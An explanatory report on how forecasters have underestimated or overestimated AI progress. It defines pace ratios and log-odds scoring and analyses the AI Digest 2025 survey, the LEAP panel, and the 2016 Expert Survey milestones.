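# Underestimating known trends in AI capability forecasting

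## What it means to see a trend and underestimate it

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters make numerical predictions about scores on standard tests, the length of tasks AI systems can finish alone, the money and computing power companies use, and the effects on work and public safety. Governments, companies and researchers use these predictions to decide when to build safety tests, write rules or hire staff.

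Some forecasters identify the right trend but expect too little progress from it. Todd (2026) found this pattern when he graded his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025, he argued that the four main drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a top score of only 32% by the end of 2026. AI models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

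A forecast of this sort contains a magnitude error, meaning that it gets the direction of a trend right but the size of the change wrong. If *x*₀ is today's value, *f* the forecast and *x* the outcome, a magnitude error occurs when *f* − *x*₀ and *x* − *x*₀ have the same sign but different sizes. Almost every numerical forecast misses by a little, so the term is useful only when the gap is large enough to change a decision or when many forecasts miss in the same direction.

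The definition covers forecasts that are too high as well as too low, and both have occurred. Todd found that nearly every group he checked had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, but that the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within three years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% of the pace it described, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. An older analysis by the American funder Open Philanthropy (2023) covered 69 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Forecasters there had underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of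 research papers, but their errors showed no bias when all the questions were pooled.

### An invented example

Suppose some quantity is 1 today and quadruples every year. A forecaster knows that it is growing but expects it only to double every year.

| Years from now | Actual value | Forecast | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

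If a quantity quadruples every year but a forecaster expects it to double, after *t* years the forecast is too low by a factor of 4^*t* / 2^*t* = 2^*t*. This factor doubles every year even though the error in the assumed growth rate stays the same. A 2-fold miss after one year could pass for bad luck, but after three years the miss is 8-fold.

The same mistake stays constant when measured by doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The true doubling time is six months, and the forecaster assumed twelve. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplications, both paths are straight lines and the true one is twice as steep (a pace ratio of 2, as defined in the next section).

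Growth like this is common in AI. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold per year since 2010. Even within that range, someone who assumes fourfold growth when the actual rate is sixfold will underestimate computing power by a factor of about 3.4 after three years.

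### Errors that resemble it

A forecaster who expects the invented quantity to stay at 1 has missed the trend and needs to see a chart of it. The chart will do little to help someone with a magnitude error, who has already looked at it and underestimated the slope.

People get the direction of a change wrong less often than its size, but it happens, even in judgements about the recent past. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

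People most often confuse a magnitude error with doubt that a measure matters, which may not be an error at all. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades on when AI will match human workers, because one of them thinks the tests say little about real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AI to match human workers fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. They disagree partly about what test scores are evidence of. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them sooner.

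Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between a capability first existing in a laboratory, products and workplaces adopting it, and society changing measurably as a result. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right, and scoring the economist's answer as a low forecast of capability would be a mistake.

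Both errors can occur in the same forecast. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He says he had expected slower gains on FrontierMath, which is a magnitude error, and had suspected that skill at problems with known answers would not carry over to new discoveries, which is a doubt about the measure. To tell the two apart, a survey needs separate questions about the score and what will follow from it.

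### How people gather forecasts

The simplest method is a one-off survey. Researchers ask many specialists, usually people who have published at the main AI conferences, for probabilities or dates. This captures the spread of opinion in a field at one moment, but respondents have little reason to work hard on their answers, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

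In a forecasting tournament, the organisers set questions with deadlines and score the answers when the deadlines pass. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 specialists and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Metaculus works in much the same way but collects forecasts continuously, and prediction markets let people bet on the answers.

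Scores only help if they reward honesty, so organisers use proper scoring rules, the best known of which is the Brier score. If a forecaster states a probability *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the event happens and *q*² when it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Shading the answer to look bold or cautious therefore increases the expected penalty.

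A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which separate surveys of different people cannot. The largest for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began monthly surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 skilled forecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers pay participants and add prizes for accuracy.

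The remaining method relies less on opinion. An analyst fits a line or curve to past data and extends it to produce a trend baseline. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and anyone can extend that trend. The method assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it, and the analyst still has to choose which years to fit.

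### Medians, intervals and resolution

In one LEAP question, for example, Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central estimate was 18%, so half of the panel gave a higher one and half a lower one.

Each expert also gave a 25th percentile (a value with a one-in-four chance of proving too high) and a 75th percentile (a value with a one-in-four chance of proving too low). The typical answers were 9% and 28%, and the outcome should fall between the two values half the time. The experts' central estimates ran from 9% at the lower quartile to 30% at the upper. This range is close to the first, but it measures disagreement between experts rather than each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions of this kind, disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation.

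How much a miss counts against a forecaster depends on the interval they gave. Outcomes should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile one time in four, so a single such result is weak evidence of poor calibration. Ten in a row on unrelated questions would happen by chance about one time in a million. But AI questions are seldom unrelated, since one strong new model can raise a dozen test scores at once, so ten misses may amount to only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

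It also matters whether a published forecast is a mode or a median. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, the mode, and that their median date was later. A reader who treats the scenario as a median will overstate how much its writers overestimated the pace of progress.

Resolution means settling a forecast question by the actual outcome. It works only if everyone understood the question the same way, so tournament and panel organisers write down in advance which source or event will decide the answer. Even so, Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because too many panelists had misread it.

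### Benchmarks and saturation

Many of the questions that have resolved concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Benchmarks suit forecasting well because their scores are public and dated.

A benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguished them, a problem known as saturation. Murphy and colleagues set the saturation threshold for FrontierMath at 90%, which models passed in 2026.

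Benchmark saturation hides the size of forecasting errors. If a forecaster predicts 85% and the best model scores 95%, the miss looks like ten points, although a harder test might have shown a much larger gap. Percentage points also mislead at low scores. Todd admits that he had not fully grasped that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who reads the early rise as two points a year would predict that a score of 10% will grow to 12%, when the trend leads to 20%.

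Scores can also overstate what models can do, because test questions leak into training data and companies tune their systems to well-known benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues treat both as reasons for caution about what a high score means. But forecasters can allow for leaks and tuning when they predict a score, so neither justifies a forecast that was too low.

### Whose forecasts people compare

AI researchers know the technology firsthand, but few have practice in forecasting, and most have never had their predictions scored. Reports often group them with other "experts." LEAP's 339 experts, for example, include 68 economists and 119 policy specialists as well as computer scientists and industry staff.

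Superforecasters, by contrast, are people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. Most of those on LEAP earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run for the American intelligence services. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has good evidence on whether knowledge of the field or skill at forecasting matters more for forecasting human-level AI.

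On most LEAP questions, the general public expects slower progress than the experts do, while superforecasters expect only slightly slower progress.

Leaders of AI companies seldom fill in these forms. Their forecasts come from essays, interviews and company documents, and often lack a precise test of success. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Sarma and colleagues warn that bold forecasts and heavy investment can reinforce each other without either being evidence for the other. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

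### Why the size matters to planners

Suppose a regulator wants a safety test ready by the time the quantity in the earlier example, which quadruples every year, reaches 64. The test takes four years to build. The regulator forecasts that the quantity will double every year and reach 64 in year six, so it starts work in year two. But the quantity reaches 64 in year three, one year into the work. When the test is ready in year six, the quantity is 4,096, and the test may no longer suit the systems it was meant for. A regulator who had missed the trend altogether would also have had no test ready in year three.

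Real safety work has lead times like this. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list unpredictability as one factor that worsens every AI risk, because capabilities often arrive sooner than experts expect and before safety measures are ready. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and that security rules should assume the shorter plausible timelines. They reason that a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists, whether or not it has been released commercially.

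Forecasts are already relevant to such decisions. The respondents Epoch AI studied gave a median 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and the rating did rise. One event cannot show that 30% was wrong. The respondents' written reasons are more informative, because many had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

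Overestimating progress also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Sarma and colleagues list compliance burdens that large companies can bear and start-ups cannot, obstacles to openly shared software, and research that nobody pursues. They therefore separate measures useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the capacity to test models, from measures that make sense only if a capability arrives by a certain date. A government can begin hiring evaluators knowing only that AI is improving, but it needs an estimate of how fast to decide whether a strict licensing rule should take effect in 2028 or 2034.

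## Measuring how far a forecast fell short

The obvious way to measure a miss is to subtract the forecast from the outcome, but this doesn't show which of two misses was worse when they are in different units. For example, AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which the median respondent was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and $14.4 billion too low on the combined revenue of three AI companies.

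Percentages at least share a unit, but differences in percentage points are misleading near the top of the scale, as well as at low scores, where they misled Todd. A ten-point gain from 50% to 60% cuts a model's failures by a fifth, but the same gain from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of them.

A fairer comparison first converts each quantity to a scale on which steady progress is a straight line.

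### Logarithms and log-odds

For a quantity with no upper limit, such as revenue or computing power, taking the natural logarithm turns growth at a constant rate into a straight line over time. If *x* grows at a constant rate *g*, then *x* = *x*₀e^(*gt*), so ln *x* = ln *x*₀ + *gt*.

A benchmark score cannot grow like that, because it stops at 100%. Forecasters usually convert it to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of tasks solved. The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of tasks solved for each task failed. It equals 1 at a score of 50%, 9 at 90% and 81 at about 98.8%. The log-odds at those scores are 0, 2.2 and 4.4, so a rise from 50% to 90% is as large on this scale as a rise from 90% to 98.8%.

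Scores on many benchmarks rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. The simplest curve of that shape is the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))), where *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed. Rearranging it gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*, so the log-odds of the score again follow a straight line. Real benchmarks follow the logistic curve only roughly, so the straight line is an approximation.

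### The pace ratio

Write *g*(*x*) for the converted value of *x*. The pace ratio is the actual change divided by the forecast change, both measured from the starting value *x*₀:

*R* = (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*₀)) / (*g*(*f*) − *g*(*x*₀))

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio of 1.5 means the quantity moved 1.5 times as far as forecasters expected, 0.5 means it moved half as far, and a negative ratio means it moved in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo applied a similar measure, the "pace of progress" multiplier, to *AI 2027*.

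For example, the best score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 35% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. In log-odds, these scores are −0.62, 0.49 and 1.52. Forecasters expected a rise of 1.11 and the actual rise was 2.14, so the pace ratio is about 1.9.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through X, a mailing list and the organisers' own contacts (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Respondents could skip any question, and the only reward mentioned on the form was a possible place on a leaderboard.

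According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's analyst thought the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, so where their forecasts were too low, most other people's probably would have been too.

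Epoch AI published the starting values, forecasts and outcomes below. The pace ratios are this report's calculations from those numbers and do not come from Epoch AI or the survey's organisers.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
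| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.5 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

RE-Bench needs separate treatment because its scores are not percentages. A score of 0 means the model did not improve the code supplied, and 1 means it matched a strong reference solution, so a model can score above 1. The ratio in the table, 1.06, uses plain differences (0.53 divided by 0.50). Using logarithms would give 1.04.

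These forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks, got two nearly right and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark results do not support a general claim that they aimed low. *AI 2027* also overestimated SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best score was 74.5%. The ratio furthest from 1 was for public concern, which rose about a fifth as much as forecasters expected.

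### How the starting value moves the ratio

The formula for the pace ratio can also be written this way:

*R* = 1 + (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*f*)) / (*g*(*f*) − *g*(*x*₀))

The fraction divides the miss by the change that forecasters expected. The miss does not depend on the starting value, but the expected change shrinks as the starting value moves closer to the forecast. A later or more accurate starting value therefore usually makes the same miss look worse.

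Several of the survey's starting values are open to dispute. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, with a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the SWE-bench figure because o3 had five attempts at each task and their rules allowed one. They note, however, that the best eligible score had reached 62% by the end of the month. They later learned that an American government institute had measured 45% on Cybench with another OpenAI model, o1, while the survey form listed 35%.

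| Question | Start and ratio in the main table | Alternative start and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%: 0.7 | 62%: 0.6; 71.7%: 0.5 |
| FrontierMath | 2%: 1.0 | 24%: 1.0 |
| Cybench | 35%: 1.9 | 45%: 2.5 |
| Revenue | $4.7bn: 1.5 | $6.4bn: 1.7 |

The miss on FrontierMath stays near zero whatever it is divided by, because the pooled median forecast was almost exactly right. But that median conceals two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI puts the median of forecasts made before o3 about 30 points below the outcome, or near 11%, and the median of those made afterwards about 10 points above it, or near 51%. The early group's pace ratio, measured from 2%, is about 2, meaning they expected half the progress that occurred. The later group's, measured from 24%, is about 0.7, because they overreacted to one striking result. The pooled median also depends on when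 people happened to answer. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 after.

On Cybench, progress in log-odds was about 1.5 times what respondents expected. They believed the score was 35% and expected it to rise to 62%, a change of 1.11 in log-odds. It actually rose from 45% to 82%, a change of 1.72. Neither 1.9 nor 2.5 isolates this error in judging the pace. The rest of the miss came from earlier progress that nobody had told respondents about. Better data would fix that part, while assuming a steeper trend would only hide it.

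### The revenue miss

Revenue is the clearest case of people underestimating a trend they could see. Forecasters predicted annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Everyone knew it was growing fast, but the outcome was still 1.9 times the median forecast.

Epoch AI doubts that much of the miss came from respondents mistaking the question about annualised revenue for one about total revenue during 2025. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind, two clearly had the full-year total in mind, and the other 22 were too vague to classify. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. She later wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had taken the question to mean total revenue during 2025, which did come to nearly $17 billion. But the misreading didn't affect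 her forecast, because she had reached it by multiplying the starting figure on the form, which was annualised.

The form's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year is about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the form's figure, while actual growth from the corrected figure was about 4.8-fold. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw, as Cotra did, the outdated figure made their forecasts too low by a factor of about 1.36, and the low growth rate made them too low by a further factor of about 1.4. Together, the two errors account for the whole 1.9-fold miss in nearly equal parts.

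Correcting the starting figure would have improved the forecast, but it would still have been too low. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, and even threefold growth from $6.4 billion reaches only $19.2 billion. If true growth is 4.8-fold, the pace ratio on a logarithmic scale is 1.4 for someone who assumes threefold growth and 2.2 for someone who assumes twofold growth.

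Threefold growth was a reasonable estimate of the recent trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Because growth sped up, a forecaster who measured the 2024 trend perfectly and extrapolated it would still have fallen well short.

Part of the acceleration was predictable, though, because the total combined two companies growing at very different speeds. When a small company grows much faster than a large one, it makes up more of the total each year and raises the overall growth rate. Epoch AI later fitted annual growth of 3.4 times for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. Respondents couldn't have had those fits, which use data from 2025, but the form listed earlier revenue figures that imply growth of about 3.4 times a year at OpenAI and 6 times at Anthropic. Extrapolating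 each company's revenue separately to December 2025 gives a total of roughly $25 billion, which is still below the actual $30.4 billion but much closer than the median answer.

The outcome is somewhat uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, while Reuters' *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* gives $21.4 billion. This difference would change the pace ratio by about 0.04, which is too little to affect the finding. You and Bye add that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

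Forecasts for 2026 look low too. In January, Cotra predicted that the three companies would reach $110 billion in December 2026. By August, according to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion, though growth may have slowed a little after the first quarter.

### Where the outcome fell in the forecast

Unlike the pace ratio, the outcome's percentile takes into account how unsure a forecaster was. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below what happened. Over many independent questions, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If most of them are above 80, the forecasts are too low.

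Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) put one of the survey's questions to a separate group. In June 2025 its 11 forecasters had a median of 72.3%, with quartiles at 62.9% and 82.3%. The outcome of 72.6% falls at about the 51st percentile. These forecasters had already seen almost half of 2025, so their success does not show that they were better than the survey's respondents. The percentile also depends heavily on the recorded outcome. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, which would have been at about the 34th percentile, and later corrected it.

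Survey respondents could add an 80% interval to each answer, and about four in five of those intervals should have contained the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified 87% did, even though the median forecast was clearly too high. On Cybench 70% did, and on revenue only 57.7% of 111 intervals did. The pace ratios for SWE-bench Verified and revenue, 0.7 and 1.5, are about equally far from 1 in proportional terms, but respondents had allowed for surprises on SWE-bench Verified and were overconfident about revenue.

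### The error in time

Planners often care most about how early something arrives. The error in time is the gap between the date a forecast was for and the date the quantity reached the forecast level. If progress is a straight line on the converted scale and the forecast is for *T* months ahead, the quantity reaches the forecast level after *T*/*R* months, which is *T*(1 − 1/*R*) months early.

For revenue, with *T* = 12 and *R* = 1.7, the formula gives five months, which matches the reported revenue. In the summer of 2025, The Information (2025) reported that OpenAI had just passed $10 billion and Anthropic $4 billion, so the total was still below the forecast of $16 billion. At the end of July, Reuters' *OpenAI hits $12 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2025) put OpenAI at $12 billion, and Anthropic reported over $5 billion for August. The total therefore passed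 $16 billion around the end of July, five months before the forecast date.

OSWorld was less regular. The formula gives a little over three months, but *CoAct-1* (2025) describes a system that scored 60.76% in August, more than four months before the date for which forecasters had predicted 60%. The system needed up to 150 steps per task to reach that score, and it scored 59.93% when limited to 100. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

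The date when AI passed the forecast score on Cybench depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the tasks with ten attempts at each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% by early October, given the same number. Between those dates, AI passed the 62% that forecasters had expected in December, but with only one attempt per task it would have done so later.

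If a quantity has not reached the forecast level by the deadline, as with the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the error in time stays unknown until the quantity reaches that level. When a forecast is too low, this can become clear before the deadline. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that her January forecast of the longest software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 already looked clearly too low in early March.

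### Ceilings and small samples

Log-odds become unstable near 100%. The Cybench outcome came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran. One more success would have raised the pace ratio from 1.9 to 2.1. *Section 3*, an online summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports that the same model scored 89% on a subset of 35 tasks, which would make the ratio 2.4. Two later models solved all 35. The pace ratio is undefined for them because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

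The ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because some test questions are faulty. Epoch AI thinks that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems probably contain errors, and the models it had run had together solved 87%. Replacing 1 − *p* with *c* − *p* in the formula, where *c* is the highest possible score, accounts for this. With a ceiling of 95%, the SWE-bench ratio falls from 0.7 to about 0.65, and with a ceiling of 90%, it falls to about 0.5. The ratio falls because a lower ceiling makes the forecast of 88% more ambitious, which means progress fell further short of it.

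FrontierMath also had faulty questions. A new version in June 2026 corrected 123 problems in the three tiers the survey had asked about and removed five more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The 40% forecast was still accurate for the test as it stood in 2025, but the faulty questions make the 40.7% outcome a less reliable measure of what models could do.

The survey's questions on OpenAI's risk ratings had yes-or-no answers, so they have no pace ratio, and the Brier score suits them better. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and 65% for the rating on models acting autonomously. Both rose, for penalties of 0.16 and 0.12. Respondents gave 30% for the rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 that this question would have no clear answer, because OpenAI had replaced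 its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, which makes the penalty 0.49. Answering 50% to every question would have given a penalty of 0.25 each time.

With so few questions, one result can decide the overall verdict. The geometric mean of the five benchmark ratios is about 1.14, which suggests mild underestimation, but without Cybench it is 1.0. The results also aren't independent, because Claude Opus 4.5 set the outcome on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* dates its release to 24 November 2025, five weeks before the deadline. If Anthropic had held it back until January, both outcomes would probably have been lower, and the forecasters would have looked less pessimistic about Cybench and more optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

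## How surveys of AI researchers have fared

The AI Digest survey covered one year and mostly attracted people who already followed AI closely. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the main source for a longer record of what working AI researchers expect. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team has kept the questions almost identical from round to round so that changes in the answers reflect changes of opinion.

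According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 researchers replied to the survey in 2016. The number rose to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and Todd gives over 1,000 for 2024. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round went to those who had published at six venues. The 2023 team reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got a 15% response rate, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

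A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so researchers could not easily have declined because of their views on AI risk. The clearest bias Grace found would push the forecasts later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and those who replied expected human-level machines about 11 years sooner than other respondents.

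### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Half estimate the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimate the probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (the fixed-years version).

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe how they turn these answers into one forecast. They first fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three points. The probability that the milestone has arrived by time *t* is

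*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. They choose the *k* and θ that bring each respondent's curve closest to the three probabilities that respondent stated. They average all the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

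A curve with two parameters cannot always pass through three points, so a fitted curve may not match a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the pooled forecast hardly changed.

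The type of average matters more. If three people give a milestone chances of 5%, 10% and 90% by 2040, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Opinions about automating every occupation are split in roughly this way, and the mean, which Grace's team uses, gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. The mean also produces oddly late dates for high probabilities. Adamczewski calculates that the pooled chance of automating every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

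### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 round included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year of trying, so he scored the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version.

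By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and he judged that ten had been. The totals nearly match, but the researchers were often wrong about which milestones would be met. Of the eight they had given at least an even chance, four were met. Six others were also met, though the researchers had thought it would take ten years for those to reach an even chance.

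| Result by February 2023 | Milestones | Years until an even chance, as forecast in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and met | Grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | 3 to 5 |
| Met early | Making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining its own game play | 10 |
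| Expected but not met | StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry | 4 to 5.5 |

The remaining 18 were neither expected nor met. Levermore concludes that AI moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. In 2016, few people would have known which way to correct any particular forecast.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. To test for a general bias, Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gave about 0.27. Shortening every expected time by the same factor gave 0.29. If the researchers' forecasts had been consistently too late or too early, one of those changes should have improved the score.

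However, 0.21 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 that someone would have got by giving all 32 milestones the same 29% chance, which was the researchers' own average. This is partly because Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90% instead of fitting a curve. The six early milestones all counted as 10% forecasts, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. The sample was also small. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, as few as 24 people answered about some milestones. Levermore also used only one of the two versions of the question.

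### Who decides that a milestone has been met

Levermore judged the milestones himself and gave a 90% range of seven to 15 met. Another person scoring the same forecasts commented on the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and reported a similar overall result but disagreed about several tasks. The commenter counted translation and high-school essays as met and speech transcription as not met. Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game play after reading the objections.

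Levermore calculated that changing only the school essay verdict to "met" would raise the number met to 11 and worsen the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, nearly as bad as answering 50% to every question.

Some of the milestones counted as late may have been feasible on time, because the survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, but Levermore could only count what laboratories had done in public. For example, the researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat humans at Angry Birds within six years. Levermore thinks it hadn't happened mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried.

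### Milestones that systems had already met

The 2022 survey was sent out in June, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The same commenter found in the raw answers that researchers still placed several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met later that year and at least one that AI had clearly met before the survey opened. He concluded that the 2016 group had probably been lucky. Levermore looked more briefly and agreed that respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments, though some medians had moved in a sensible direction. For example, the expected time until AI could answer open-ended questions had fallen from ten years to about three.

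Grace and colleagues kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. This makes the survey rounds comparable, but it means they asked people "how many years until" AI could do things it may already have done. A gamma curve also allows only positive waiting times, so even if everyone knew that AI had achieved a task, the pooled curve would place the achievement slightly in the future.

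That can't explain an answer of five years, though. Researchers seem to have given late dates because they didn't know what the best systems could already do, a problem similar to the out-of-date starting values in the AI Digest survey.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

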